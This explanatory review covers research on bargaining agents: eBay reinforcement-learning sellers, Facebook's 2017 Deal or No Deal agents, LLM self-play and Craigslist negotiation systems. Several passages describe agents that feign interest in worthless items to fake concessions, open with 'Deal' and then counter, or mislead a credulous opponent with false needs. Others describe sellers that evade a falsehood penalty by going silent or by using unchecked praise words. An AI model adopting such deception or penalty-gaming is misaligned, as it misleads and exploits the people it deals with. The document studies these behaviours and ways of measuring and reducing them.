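In studies where negotiators chose their own openings, the size of the first offer and the value of the deal correlated at 0.62. This may be partly because sellers with better goods asked for more. The effect of 1.14 comes from experiments that assigned the openings, so it shows that the ambitious offer caused the better price.

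The first two rows of the table, though, count only negotiations that ended in a deal, so they leave out failures, as does a model that copies only successful dialogues. The evidence on impasses comes from seven studies. By a standard conversion, their average effect means the odds of failure are about 2.1 times as high after an ambitious opening as after a moderate one. If 10% of negotiations fail after a moderate opening, about 19% fail after an ambitious one.

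An ambitious opening offer can still raise a seller's average gain, even though it leads to fewer sales. Suppose a seller will accept $60 and usually sells for $80 after a moderate opening, with 90% of negotiations ending in a sale. The seller gains 0.9 × $20 = $18 on average. If agreed prices have a standard deviation of $5, an ambitious opening raises the price by 1.14 × $5 = $5.70 and lowers the deal rate to 81%, for an average gain of 0.81 × $25.70, or about $20.80. On these figures, the seller gains about $2.80 more per negotiation, roughly half the increase in price.

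Results also vary a lot around the averages. Petrowsky and colleagues estimate that the true advantage of moving first lies between −0.32 and 1.16 in 80% of settings, so in some settings it is better to wait. For example, a seller who doesn't know what an item is worth may open below what the buyer was about to offer.

The effects on both prices and impasses were smaller in negotiations with more issues. An opening offer on several issues gives away information about what the negotiator wants. If a job candidate opens by asking for Boston, a recruiter who also wants Boston can pretend to prefer Chicago and demand something in return for "conceding". Results from haggling over a price are therefore a weaker guide to games such as dividing books, hats and balls.

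Petrowsky and colleagues also ran two experiments, with 2,121 participants, to find out why first offers work. Selective accessibility explained why counter-offers moved toward the first offer, while anger explained the impasses and the lower satisfaction. A model trained to imitate human counter-offers would be open to the same influence, since its training data contain the higher counters that people make after higher openings. Its partner could exploit this even if the model never considered the features of a house that might justify a higher price.

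### Haggling on eBay

In laboratory experiments, the stakes are low and most participants are beginners. The online marketplace eBay provides a test with real goods and money. Under its Best Offer system, a seller posts a list price and invites buyers to propose a lower one. The seller can accept, decline or counter, and each side can make up to three offers, which each expire after 48 hours. If the seller declines, the buyer can make another offer or pay the list price.

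Backus, Blake and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, studied about 25 million of these exchanges from 2012 and 2013. The average first offer was 61% of the list price, and the most common was exactly half. Sellers accepted roughly three in ten first offers, countered about as many and declined the rest. Prices agreed through bargaining averaged 73% of the list price.

Only 45% of the exchanges ended in agreement. In some of the failures, no price would have suited both sides, but it is hard to say how many. Backus and colleagues also cite Myerson and Satterthwaite's 1983 proof that when neither side knows the other's valuation, or whether a mutually beneficial price exists, even ideal negotiators will sometimes miss a deal that would have benefited both, whatever bargaining procedure they use.

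Nobody can observe these valuations directly, but we can infer something about them from offers. If a buyer accepts $70, the item is presumably worth at least $70 to that buyer. Freyberger and Larsen, in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, use such inferences to put upper and lower bounds on the gains from trade on eBay and on how often bargaining fails even though both sides could have gained from a deal. These bounds can show that people miss worthwhile deals, but finding out whether a different strategy would have done better requires trying one.

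### An agent trained against simulated people

Green and Plunkett did this with reinforcement learning in *The Science of the Deal* (2022). In a later account, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2023), they explain why they could not train their agent by having it play against itself, the method that produced the best chess programs, such as AlphaZero. Self-play works in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, because a strategy that is optimal against a perfect opponent is safe against everyone. In bargaining, both sides lose if they fail to agree, and a strategy that works against one type of partner may fail against another, so the agent had to practise on something that behaved like people.

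An RL agent could not practise on eBay itself because it would have needed millions of listings and offers, so Green and Plunkett began with imitation. They trained a neural network on the eBay records to predict when buyers arrive, what they offer and how sellers respond, given the details of the listing and the offers so far. They then used RL to train agents inside this simulated market, either as sellers facing simulated buyers or as buyers facing simulated sellers. The agents could bargain with millions of these simulated buyers and sellers in a couple of days.

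As a buyer, the agent made lower opening offers than people do and bargained for longer. It bought more items than human buyers and paid less for them. As a seller, it rejected most first offers and sold more items at higher prices than human sellers. Because the agent did better on both price and number of sales, the results are much stronger evidence that people were bargaining badly than a better price alone would be.

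Most surprisingly, the seller agent tended to reject generous offers, those that asked for only a small discount. Green and Plunkett explain that a buyer who makes such an offer would probably pay more, and that rejecting it signals that the price is firm. Human buyers often responded by paying the full list price. The agent also treated offers as evidence of how desirable the item was, which would affect its chances of selling to other buyers.

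The claim in *The Science of the Deal* that human sellers ignore these signals may be a little too strong. Using the same eBay records, Send and Serena (2022) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Insistent Bargaining* that sellers were more likely to repeat their asking price when a buyer's offer was particularly lenient or tough. Some sellers evidently do respond to a generous offer by holding firm, though less consistently than the agent.

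Green and Plunkett extracted simple rules that a person could follow, such as declining most first offers. These rules reproduced most of the agents' advantage and also beat human buyers and sellers on both price and number of sales. A lack of computing power therefore explains little of why people did worse. An explicit strategy model for this market could be a few lines of code, with a language model trained by imitation to write the messages.

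### How far to trust the simulated market

Green and Plunkett evaluated the agents largely in a model of the market, and the result for generous offers is especially sensitive to that model. Suppose an item has a list price of $100, a buyer offers $95, and the item would be worth $60 to the seller if this buyer left. Declining gains $5 if the buyer pays in full and loses $35 if the buyer leaves. Ignoring further offers, declining is worthwhile only if at least seven in eight such buyers go on to pay the list price. For an offer of $80, only half would need to. If the simulated buyers are slightly too willing to pay the full price, declining generous offers will seem profitable when it actually loses money, and RL will train the agent to do it.

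Part of the problem is that buyers and sellers on eBay can attach a short message to an offer, but the public data record only that a message existed, not its text. If polite messages tend to get offers accepted and rude ones get them rejected, the simulator can only reproduce the mix of acceptances and rejections, with no visible reason for either.

A natural experiment in Germany shows that words do affect the outcome. On 23 May 2016, eBay's German site began letting bargainers send messages on its website but not in its mobile app. In *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) compared the two groups of users before and after the change. Messages made the bargainers who used them 8 percentage points more likely to reach a deal, which reduced breakdowns by 14%. Only about 6% of exchanges with desktop buyers included a message, so the effect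 on the whole market was small. This suggests that a system that bargains entirely in words has to do more than choose a good price.

The third limitation is that the simulator had no examples of how sellers respond to offers people never make, such as $0, which an RL agent might try during training. Green and Plunkett restricted the agent to offers that were common in the data. They say that penalizing unusual offers instead does not seem to work well in practice, because training swings between increasing the reward and avoiding the penalty.

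The agent was restricted to moves that people already make, and it improved on people by choosing better among them. The human data therefore contained the moves needed for a stronger strategy. This approach probably worked as well as it did because eBay limits each side to three offers. In a longer conversation, even familiar moves soon lead to situations that don't appear in the data.

Finally, the simulated buyers don't learn. They respond to a rejection as buyers did in 2012 and 2013, when most sellers were less stubborn. If every seller started declining generous offers, buyers would have good reason to stop making them.

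### What experienced bargainers do

A system could learn from better bargainers than the average eBay user. In the American data, Backus and colleagues found that buyers with more bargaining experience paid less, and that experienced sellers received more. For new products, which have a well-known market price, the buyer's experience made no statistically significant difference. For used goods, differences between buyers explained more of the variation in prices and agreements than differences between sellers or products did, although some of the differences between buyers will be in how much they wanted the item.

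Sellers also learned what to write in the weeks after German eBay introduced messages. The wording that repeat sellers used became more alike, while buyers' messages remained largely random. Messages that resembled those of experienced sellers were more likely to succeed. Backus and colleagues estimate that this advantage is nearly as large as the whole benefit of having messages.

These findings support more selective imitation. A developer could train on dialogues by experienced sellers. This avoids the main fault of selecting dialogues by outcome, because the sellers' failed negotiations stay in the data. But the evidence is a correlation. People who were good at bargaining from the start may have done more of it, and experienced sellers may stock goods that are easier to sell. Green and Plunkett's comparison is also with human buyers and sellers in general, so it does not show how much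 an agent would gain over the best of them.

### When a low score is not a mistake

The experiments and the eBay study both measure how well people bargain by the points or money they get. People may want other things, in which case accepting a low score can be sensible.

Sellers on eBay tend to accept first offers on cheap items immediately, and buyers of cheap items more often pay the list price without haggling. Backus and colleagues take this as a sign that making an offer takes a fixed amount of effort, which is worthwhile for a $500 camera but not for a $15 book. Buyers who chose the slowest delivery, and so were presumably in less of a hurry, also got lower prices. The RL agent bargained longer than people partly because it lost nothing by spending more time, so some of its advantage over a busy human buyer comes from that difference rather than from better judgement.

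Fairness is another goal. Backus and colleagues found that people often offer the midpoint between the last two offers, and that the other side is more likely to accept such an offer. *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, a research summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that midpoint offers are accepted more often than even slightly more generous ones. Fairness is therefore partly a matter of strategy, because a buyer who only wanted a low price would still do well to open low, which brings the midpoint down, and then propose the midpoint. With a list price of $100, an opening of $50 puts the midpoint at $75, and an opening of $40 puts it at $70.

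Relationships also affect how people divide resources. Thompson and DeHarpport (1998), in *Relationships goal incompatibility and communal orientation relationships in negotiations*, found that friends who felt more responsible for each other's needs were more likely to divide resources equally. The lower satisfaction that Petrowsky and colleagues found after ambitious offers could also affect relationships, since a supplier who feels cheated may not come back. Experiments that end after one deal don't measure this effect on later deals.

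These objections are much weaker for lose-lose agreements. In the job example, the 60–60 agreement is as equal as the 35–35 compromise and better for both sides, so fairness cannot explain why a pair would choose the compromise. Haste might explain a missed trade between holiday and start date, but two people who both want Boston could have saved time by saying so. The best evidence that people bargain badly therefore comes from negotiations over several issues, where both sides can gain. The evidence from bargaining over a single price is less certain, and it depends on whether the person who got the worse deal minded.

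A developer faces the same question when choosing a reward. If someone is moving house on Friday and wants the sofa gone by Thursday, an agent that holds out for another $20 has bargained badly for them. A model that imitates human transcripts picks up some of the concern for speed and goodwill that people show in them, but reinforcement learning that rewards only price will train it away.

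## Dividing books, hats and balls: the Deal or No Deal experiments

The usual argument against pure imitation comes from the item-division experiments of 2017. Lewis and colleagues, then at Facebook's AI research laboratory, found that a network trained on human dialogues wrote fluent English but compromised too readily. They tried two ways of making it aim for points instead. Both worked very well against another program, but results against people were mixed, and which system looks best depends on which average is used.

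### The game and its human players

This is the game Alice and Bob played. The pool holds five to seven items, and each player has private values for them that add up to 10. Every item has value for at least one player and some have value for both, so the two can't both score 10. They chat in free text until one of them marks the deal as done. Each then enters the division separately, and if the entries conflict, both score 0. After ten turns they may also give up, in which case both score 0.

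Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues on 2,236 scenarios from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The players agreed in 80.1% of the dialogues, and 76.9% of their deals were Pareto-optimal. In the other 23.1%, at least one player could have scored more without the other scoring less.

The players averaged 6.0 points. If that figure counts failures as 0, agreed deals averaged 6.0/0.801, or about 7.5 points, so failed negotiations lowered the average by 1.5 points. The pay may explain some of the failures. A worker earned $0.15 per dialogue, plus $0.05 for a maximal score, so a deal worth 5 points paid the same as no deal. A worker with an irritating partner lost no money by walking away, and one in a hurry had little reason to hold out for another point or two.

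### Four negotiators built from one network

The first system is the imitation model, which learns to predict the words of both players. When it writes, it samples at a temperature of 0.5, which squares each word's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the earlier seller, "Deal" had a probability of 0.4 and each of six counter-offers had a probability of 0.1. If the replies all start with different words, squaring raises the chance of acceptance from 40% to 73%. Some of the system's readiness to compromise may therefore come from this setting.

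The second system adds RL. One copy of the imitation model practises against another copy that never changes. At the end of each dialogue, every word *xₜ* that the learning copy wrote receives the weight

R(xₜ) = γ^(T−t) (r − μ)

and training changes the network's parameters θ by

θ ← θ + η Σ R(xₜ) ∇ log p(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁, g)

*r* is the agent's score, μ is the average score so far, *g* is the agent's item counts and values, and η sets the step size. ∇ log p is the direction of change in the parameters that would most increase the probability of that word in that context. The update makes every word the agent wrote more probable if *r* is above μ and less probable if *r* is below μ.

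The factor γ is 0.95 and T is the length of the dialogue, so later words count for more. In a dialogue of 50 words, about the average length, the first word gets 8% of the weight of the last. An opening demand therefore gets much less credit than the closing "deal", even if it won the game.

The update also can't separate the words that earned the points from the words around them, so it can damage the agent's English. When Lewis and colleagues let both copies learn, the agents' language drifted away from human language, so the researchers kept the partner fixed. They also followed every fourth RL update with a supervised update on human dialogues. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) still warned that RL on words often produces ungrammatical or repetitive messages.

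The third system uses rollouts and leaves the imitation model's training unchanged. Before each reply, it samples 10 candidate messages. For each candidate, it simulates five continuations to the end of the dialogue, writing both players' messages. It scores each continuation by multiplying the points the agent would win by the probability the network gives to that final division, because the agent earns nothing if the two players' final divisions don't match. It then sends the candidate with the highest average score.

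Rollouts would probably have stopped Bob, the imitation model, from giving away the only item it needed. Every simulated dialogue that followed "deal" would have left Bob with books that were worth nothing to it and a score of 0. If even one of the other nine candidates had been a counter-offer, it would have scored higher, provided that the simulated Alice sometimes gave way.

The fourth system runs rollouts with the RL-trained network.

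### Large gains against a program, small ones against people

The imitation model scored 5.4 against a copy of itself. Against the same opponent, the model trained with RL scored 7.1 to 4.2, the model using rollouts scored 7.3 to 5.1, and the model combining both scored 8.3 to 4.2. The combined model also reached agreement in 94.4% of its dialogues, compared with 87.9% when two imitation models negotiated.

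Lewis and colleagues then tested all four with Mechanical Turk workers, who believed they were talking to other people. The scores over all dialogues count a failure to agree as 0.

| System | Deal rate | Agent's score, all dialogues | Human's score, all dialogues | Agent's score, agreed deals | Human's score, agreed deals | Deals that were Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 76.5% | 4.7 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 7.6 | 66.2% |
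| RL | 67.3% | 4.3 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 69.1% |
| Rollouts | 72.1% | 5.2 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 78.3% |
| RL and rollouts | 57.2% | 4.6 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 82.4% |

Over all dialogues, adding rollouts alone raised the agent's average score above the imitation model's, while adding RL alone lowered it. The system that combined them was the only one to outscore its human partners, but it earned slightly less than the imitation model. It came out ahead because its partners averaged only 4.2 points, compared with 5.8 for the imitation model's partners. The two sides' total fell from 10.5 points per dialogue with the imitation model to 8.8 with the combined system.

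The combined system has by far the highest average score on agreed deals, but that average leaves out the 43% of its dialogues that ended without a deal. This measure also favours any agent that takes a hard line, because such an agent reaches deals only with partners and in scenarios where its demands are acceptable. At 8.0 points per deal, the combined system would have needed to reach a deal in 65% of its dialogues to match the average score of rollouts alone across all dialogues.

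The Pareto figures have the same problem. Multiplying them by the deal rate gives the share of all dialogues that ended in a Pareto-optimal deal, which is about 47% for the combined system, 51% for imitation, 56% for rollouts and 62% for two people.

Lewis and colleagues write that agents trained with RL outperformed their supervised counterparts in negotiations with humans. This is true of the points scored in agreed deals and of the gap between the agent and its partner, but not of the agent's average score across all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal. Facebook's announcement, *Deal or no deal training AI bots to negotiate*, went further and described the best agent's performance as matching that of human negotiators. The system combining RL and rollouts did roughly match the people it faced, but it averaged 4.6 points, while two people playing each other averaged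 6.0 each. Rollouts alone would have served a user better, unless the user cared more about outscoring the other side than about their own score.

The reward-driven agents lost deals because they tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which tired people out. Dialogues with the combined system averaged 7.2 turns, compared with 5.3 for the imitation model. The imitation model usually agreed to the repeated demands, but people often preferred to score 0. *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* later argued that agents could not learn about this reaction by training with a fixed partner.

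The combined system also sometimes began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a different offer. In the human transcripts, such words usually come at the end of a dialogue, and the partner rarely bargains any further. The simulated partner had presumably learned to stop bargaining at that point too, so the tactic seemed to work in training, but human partners found it frustrating.

### A copy that did worse than the people it copied

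The human players earned about 6.0 points on average, and a perfect copy of them would have earned the same. The imitation model earned 4.7. It reached a deal 76.5% of the time, close to the human rate, but averaged only 6.2 points per deal, compared with about 7.5 for the human players.

This weakens the 2017 experiment as evidence for the argument. The argument is that the demonstrators' strategy limits a model that imitates them, but the model scored 1.3 points below its demonstrators, a gap their strategy doesn't explain. Rollouts recovered half a point of that gap. None of the four systems did as well with a human partner as another human did, so the experiment shows a way to partly make up for poor imitation, but leaves open whether training on outcomes can produce a better negotiator than the people imitated.

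A second round of tests was more favourable. *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017) reports 1,415 new dialogues on Mechanical Turk with a better-tuned version of the same network. It also tests a new design that plans each message before writing it.

| Average score against people | Word by word | With a message plan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.30 | 5.42 |
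| RL | 6.01 | 6.26 |
| Rollouts | 6.99 | 7.45 |

Two people playing each other averaged 6.64. This time RL raised the agent's own score, and rollouts pushed it above the human average. The word-by-word imitation model again scored about 1.3 points below the people. Yarats and Lewis don't report deal rates or partners' scores for these tests, so we can't tell whether the agents still won at their partners' expense.

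The plan is one of 50 codes that the network learns for each pool of items. Training assigns each message the code that best predicts the next message and the likely deal, regardless of the message's wording. Messages that propose the same division therefore tend to share a code even when they have few words in common. One part of the network picks a code and another puts it into English. RL then adjusts only the first part, so it doesn't change how the network puts codes into English.

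The separation also stopped much of the badgering. An RL agent of the older type repeated a message word for word in 12% of its dialogues with another program, compared with 1% for the new one. Rollouts benefited because the ten candidates now came from ten different codes, so the system had real alternatives to choose between rather than ten paraphrases of one demand.

With imitation alone, the plan raised the score against the older model from 5.33 to 6.75, but raised it by only 0.12 against people. A developer who tested the new design only against other programs would have overestimated its benefit with people by a factor of more than ten.

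### The same game with large language models

Researchers have since repeated the game with models trained on far more English than the 2017 network, which learned the language from these dialogues alone. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) tested GPT-3.5 in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. Without any training on the game, it averaged 0.7 against people. After they trained it to imitate 300 human dialogues in which the player scored points, its average rose to 4.8. The 2017 imitation model scored almost the same, although slightly different rules and pay make the comparison rough.

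The researchers then had copies of the model play each other and trained it to imitate the dialogues that scored above average. Two rounds of this raised its score against people to 5.7, and a third lowered it to 5.5. When they started from the model without training it on human dialogues, ten rounds raised its score against people from 0.8 to 4.9 and its deal rate with them from 13.3% to 76.5%.

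The gains came almost entirely from those extra agreements. When dialogues with people ended in a deal, scores did not rise from round to round. The 2017 agents, by contrast, got better terms but made fewer deals. At first, the later model proposed items that did not exist and made other basic errors, so it could easily gain points just by finishing the game. Its partners also earned $0.20 for each point, so walking away cost them money.

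An explicit strategy improved the terms more. In *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023), a prompted model used its partner's offers to estimate what the partner valued, then chose its next move based on that estimate. It averaged 7.6 points against people, compared with 6.7 for the same approach without the estimate and 4.8 for a model that only followed examples from an expert player. The human partners' scores did not fall. Only 11 people took part, with three games against each version, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The result is still a useful counterexample to the combined system of 2017, because this agent gained by finding out what the other side wanted.

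### Asking for items in order to give them up

Lewis and colleagues' best-known finding from the 2017 experiment is that their agents used deception. In numerous dialogues, an agent asked for an item that was worthless to it and later gave the item up as if making a concession.

In one example from "Deal or No Deal", the pool held four books, two hats and a ball. For the agent, which used reinforcement learning and rollouts, each hat was worth 5 points and everything else nothing. For the human, each book was worth 1 point, each hat 2 and the ball 2. The agent first offered the ball and asked for everything else, but the human refused. The agent then asked for only the hats and the human accepted, so the agent scored 10 and the human 6. Because the agent's first demand included four books that were worthless to it, it could concede them and still get a perfect score.

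Lewis and colleagues conclude that their agents learned to deceive by trying to achieve their goals, without anyone designing them to. They note that deceit requires a guess about what the other side believes, but the agent did not need one to produce this dialogue. Rollouts favour a greedy opening whenever simulated partners tend to refuse it and then accept something smaller, whatever the reason.

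It is also debatable whether the agent deceived anyone. It demanded books it had no use for, but it never claimed to value them. The only false statement in the dialogue came from the human, who turned down the ball by saying it was "not going to give me anything" when it was worth 2 points. The human might also have accepted the hats-only offer if the agent had opened with it.

It is also not clear that the tactic came from pursuing reward. Lewis and colleagues describe the people in their data as generally honest, but Facebook's announcement calls feigned interest a tactic that people use regularly. The sample dialogue in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Deal or No Deal Negotiator* seems to contain an example. A player whose books were worth nothing opened with "i love basketball and reading", then gave up the books and balls for a hat worth 8 points. An imitation model could have learned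 the tactic from transcripts like this one. Showing that reward made it more common would require counting how often the imitation model and the people used it, and the 2017 paper contains no such count.

In the later GPT-3.5 experiment on the same game, the share of messages that were false or inconsistent fell from 27% to 6% over rounds of self-play. This measure counts impossible offers and broken agreements as well as lies about point values, so much of the fall may reflect fewer mistakes. The result still suggests that an agent can raise its score in this game while being mostly accurate.

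### Penalizing false statements

If reward can encourage dishonesty, a developer can try to penalize it. *Conversational AI for Positive-sum Retailing under Falsehood Control* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a simulated fruit stand. The seller knows the quality and profit margin of the apples, bananas and oranges, while the buyer knows only which fruit they like. The seller can therefore gain by praising a poor fruit with a high margin.

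They trained a language model on 4,232 human dialogues from this game and then applied RL. The seller's reward was 1 if the buyer chose the fruit that was best for the seller, 0 for any other fruit and −1 if the buyer chose nothing. A simple program searched the seller's messages for claims that a fruit was the best or the worst and checked them against the true qualities. A false claim reduced the reward by 2, so a seller who lied and made the ideal sale got −1, the same as for no sale.

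Across 423 test scenarios, human sellers made 58 claims of this kind, of which 18 (31%) were false. The imitation model had learned to make false claims from the sellers' dialogue, and it made them somewhat more often: 32 of its 82 claims (39%) were false. RL without the penalty did not raise this rate. Across ten versions of the model saved during training, about a third of the claims were false, roughly the human rate.

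With the penalty, every version made at most one false claim. But eight of the ten versions made no claims about the best or worst fruit at all, true or false. This happened because the penalty makes all the seller's words in the dialogue less probable, including "the best", and avoiding the phrase is simpler than learning to check it against the quality of each fruit.

Liao, Dong and colleagues tried halving the penalty, and separately tried adding a small bonus for making such claims. Some versions then went silent and others lied again. The detector also looked only for "best" and "worst", so a seller could call a bad banana "the freshest" without penalty. It would have missed feigned interest too, because asking for something is not a false statement.

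More recently, *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured deception by how far a conversation moves the listener's beliefs away from the truth. A language model estimates those beliefs before and after the conversation. Across four tasks, including the item-division game, this measure agreed with human judgements of deception better than counting false statements did. In principle, it can detect misleading demands as well as lies.

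They used it as a penalty in a task where a seller persuades a buyer to view a house. RL cut the deception score from 0.49, for a standard instruction-trained model, to 0.11, but it also cut the seller's task reward from 0.53 to 0.40. Training the model to imitate a filtered set of dialogues lowered the score to 0.25 and left the reward nearly unchanged at 0.52.

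## Bargaining on Craigslist listings: separating strategy from wording

In the item-division game, the imitation model scored 1.3 points less than the people it copied, so it had not copied them accurately. He et al. (2018) thought that a single network struggles to learn what to offer and how to phrase it at the same time. They built a system that learned the two separately and tested it on the item-division game and on a new task with real goods.

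The new task used 1,402 advertisements from the San Francisco Bay Area pages of Craigslist, a classified-advertising website. The goods included flats, furniture, cars, bikes and phones. Workers on Mechanical Turk played the buyer and the seller. Both saw the list price, and the buyer also received a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of that price. Either player could make a formal offer at any time, which the other could accept or reject, and either could quit.

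The 6,682 dialogues average 15.5 words per turn, compared with 7.6 in those about books and hats. People praised the goods, offered free delivery and asked for discounts on behalf of sick relatives. The price is only a small part of what a word-by-word model has to learn from this text.

### One offer, three components

In one dialogue, a seller lists a ten-year-old television at $275. The buyer says this is a little high for its age and asks, "How about 150?"

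A parser first turns the buyer's message into the dialogue act propose(150). Its hand-written rules look for prices and key phrases such as "go lower". They treat the first price someone mentions as a proposal and a new price after that as a counter-offer.

A manager then chooses the next act. It is a seq2seq network that reads and writes acts, of which there are fewer than ten types. It also receives prices on a scale where 1 is the agent's target and 0 is its bottom line. For a seller, the target is the list price, here $275, and He and colleagues set the bottom line at 70% of that, or $192.50. The $150 offer becomes (150 − 192.5)/(275 − 192.5) = −0.52, which is negative because the offer is below the seller's bottom line. Suppose the manager chooses counter(0.64), or about $245, which is what the human seller asked for.

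Finally, a generator chooses the wording. It searches the training data for counter-offers that people wrote after a proposal, with the prices blanked out. It ranks them by how closely the message before each one resembles the buyer's message, picks one of the best matches and fills in the price. A template such as "I can't go that low, how about [price]?" would become "I can't go that low, how about $245?"

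The human seller also offered free delivery, and the buyer accepted that offer while bargaining the price down to $225. The act counter(245) cannot represent delivery, so the manager could not plan to offer it, although the generator might happen to retrieve a sentence that promises it.

This design lets a developer change the manager without altering the language. He and colleagues trained one manager by imitation and others by RL. They also built a hybrid in which a simple learned model picks the type of act and a hand-written rule sets the price. The rule proposes the midpoint of the two sides' current prices, which would be $212.50 for the television. It rejects any offer worse than the agent's bottom line and accepts all others.

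### Results against people

He and colleagues measured each deal on a utility scale. An agent gets 1 for a deal at its own target, 0 at the midpoint between the list price and the buyer's target, and −1 at the other side's target. The television buyer had a target of $192, so the midpoint was $233.50 and each point was worth $41.50. The sale at $225 gave the buyer 0.20 and the seller −0.20.

Mechanical Turk workers bargained with a randomly chosen system or with another worker, then rated how human their partner's behaviour seemed.

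| Worker's partner | Partner's utility | Deal rate | Human-likeness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | −0.07 | 91% | 4.3 |
| Imitation over words | −0.32 | 75% | 3.0 |
| Imitation over dialogue acts | 0.06 | 84% | 3.3 |
| Dialogue acts with the pricing rule | 0.23 | 75% | 3.6 |
| RL for utility, over words | 1.00 | 31% | 1.7 |
| RL for utility, over dialogue acts | 1.00 | 22% | 2.8 |

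For the television buyer, a utility of −0.32 would mean paying about $247, and 0.06 would mean paying about $231. The two sides' utilities add up to zero in every deal, so people playing each other would average exactly 0 if both players were counted. The −0.07 presumably covers one player from each pair, and the difference between it and 0.06 is too small to conclude much from.

Both imitation models learned from the same dialogues without any reward, but the word-level model bargained clearly worse than people, while the act-level model did about as well as they did. Much of the word-level model's weakness therefore came from learning strategy and wording together, not from the strategy of the people it copied. The item-division game gave a similar result, with averages of 4.7 points for imitation over words, 5.2 for imitation over acts and 5.5 for people.

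Two conversations about a $60 fitness tracker show the difference. The word-level buyer offered $52, was told the price was still $60, and replied "yes, i can do that". The act-level buyer opened at $36 and paid $49. He and colleagues attribute the word-level buyer's quick agreement to how often phrases such as "deal" and "I can do that" appear in the transcripts. This fits the earlier example of the seller with a $60 offer, where "Deal" was the most likely single reply.

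The two systems differed in more than whether they separated strategy from wording. The manager received prices already measured against its own target, while the word-level model had to learn from raw numbers whether $150 was a good offer. The manager's input also included every act since the start of the dialogue, while the word-level model's input went back only three messages. Either difference could explain part of the improvement, and the experiment did not test them separately.

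### Counting the failed negotiations

The RL agents' perfect utility of 1.00 can only be an average over agreed deals. If failures had counted as 0, the word-level agent would have needed about 3.2 per deal to average 1.00, which means a price far beyond its own target. The item-division scores of He and colleagues, however, seem to include failures. There, the word-level RL agent averaged 2.9 points with a 33% deal rate, which would be a plausible 8.8 points per deal.

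To compare whole negotiations, we have to score the ones that end without a deal. A score of 0 treats no deal as equal to a deal at the midpoint between the two sides' targets. A score of −1, which He and colleagues used as the reward for no deal in RL training, treats it as equal to a deal at the other side's target. A score of −1 is right for a buyer who would otherwise pay the list price, because the list price is the seller's target.

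| System | Average utility if a failure is worth 0 | Average utility if a failure is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | −0.06 | −0.15 |
| Imitation over words | −0.24 | −0.49 |
| Imitation over dialogue acts | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| Dialogue acts with the pricing rule | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| RL for utility, over words | 0.31 | −0.38 |
| RL for utility, over dialogue acts | 0.22 | −0.56 |

Imitation over acts beats imitation over words in both columns, so that result does not depend on how we count failures. The case for RL does depend on it, because the word-level RL agent has the best average if a failure is worth 0 but falls well behind the pricing rule if a failure is worth −1. The two have equal averages when a failure is worth −0.31. For the television, this means the RL buyer is the better choice only if going without the set is no worse than paying about $246 for it.

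### What reinforcement learning did to the conversations

The word-level agent trained for utility almost always opened with "i can pick it up" and then named its target price. Its three most frequent sentences made up 81.6% of its messages. When He and colleagues rewarded word-level agents for fair deals or for long conversations instead, each agent used only three different sentences.

RL over acts avoided this because it changed only the manager, and the wording still came from human messages. But the agent had trained against an imitation model that usually gave in, so it was just as rigid about its price as the word-level version, and it closed even fewer deals with people.

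The comparison somewhat disadvantaged word-level RL. In the item-division game, He and colleagues left out the supervised updates that Lewis and colleagues had mixed into RL to preserve the language. With those updates, the word-level agent might have repeated itself less.

The act-level agents did not always meet their RL objectives, either. The agent rewarded for long conversations averaged 11.8 turns with people, while the imitation model it started from averaged 14.0. The agent rewarded for fairness had a gap of 0.56 between the two sides' utilities, compared with 0.12 for the imitation model. The fairness figures are rough. Each is exactly twice the average utility, so He et al. probably computed them from the averages, which lets good and bad deals cancel out.

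### Earlier agents that traded without writing

Researchers had already trained negotiating agents to choose moves instead of words. *Learning non-cooperative dialogue behaviours* (Efstathiou and Lemon, 2014) used reinforcement learning to train an agent for a two-player trading game called Taikun. On its turn, the agent could propose one of six swaps, such as a sheep for a rock, or do nothing. It won 49.5% of games against a rule-based opponent, which won 45.6%. The researchers then gave the agent three extra statements, such as "I really need rock", and an opponent programmed to believe them. The agent learned to mislead the opponent with these statements and won 59.2% of games.

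The board game Settlers of Catan was a harder test. Four players collect resources, trade them and build settlements. In *Strategic Dialogue Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Cuayáhuitl, Keizer and Lemon trained an agent to choose among 70 trade offers and three replies (accept, reject and counter-offer). Its input was 160 numbers describing the board and its resources. The agent won 53% of games against three copies of a standard rule-based program, where an equally good player would win 25%.

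A trader that imitated people's offers from 32 recorded games won only 27% of games against the same opponents. But it imitated only the offers and used the standard program's rules to answer other players. The RL agent learned both to make offers and to answer them, and Cuayáhuitl and colleagues think that knowing when to accept, reject or counter was crucial to winning. Some of RL's advantage may therefore have come from learning how to reply, which the imitation trader was not trained to do.

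In *Evaluating Persuasion Strategies and Deep Reinforcement Learning methods for Negotiation Dialogue agents*, Keizer, Guhe and colleagues (2017) then tested both traders against experienced human players. Each person faced three copies of the same program. People won two of 11 games against the RL trader, four of nine against the imitation trader, and five of 17 against a trader with hand-written negotiation rules. The RL trader did best and the imitation trader worst, as the argument against imitation predicts, but Keizer and colleagues call the sample too small for strong claims. If people had won two more games against the RL trader, it would have done worse than the hand-written rules.

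These agents did not need open-ended language because what each player gives and receives fully describes a Catan trade. A Craigslist seller also has to answer questions about scratches and chargers, so He and colleagues needed a generator that took the conversation as input.

### Predicting the tactic before the sentence

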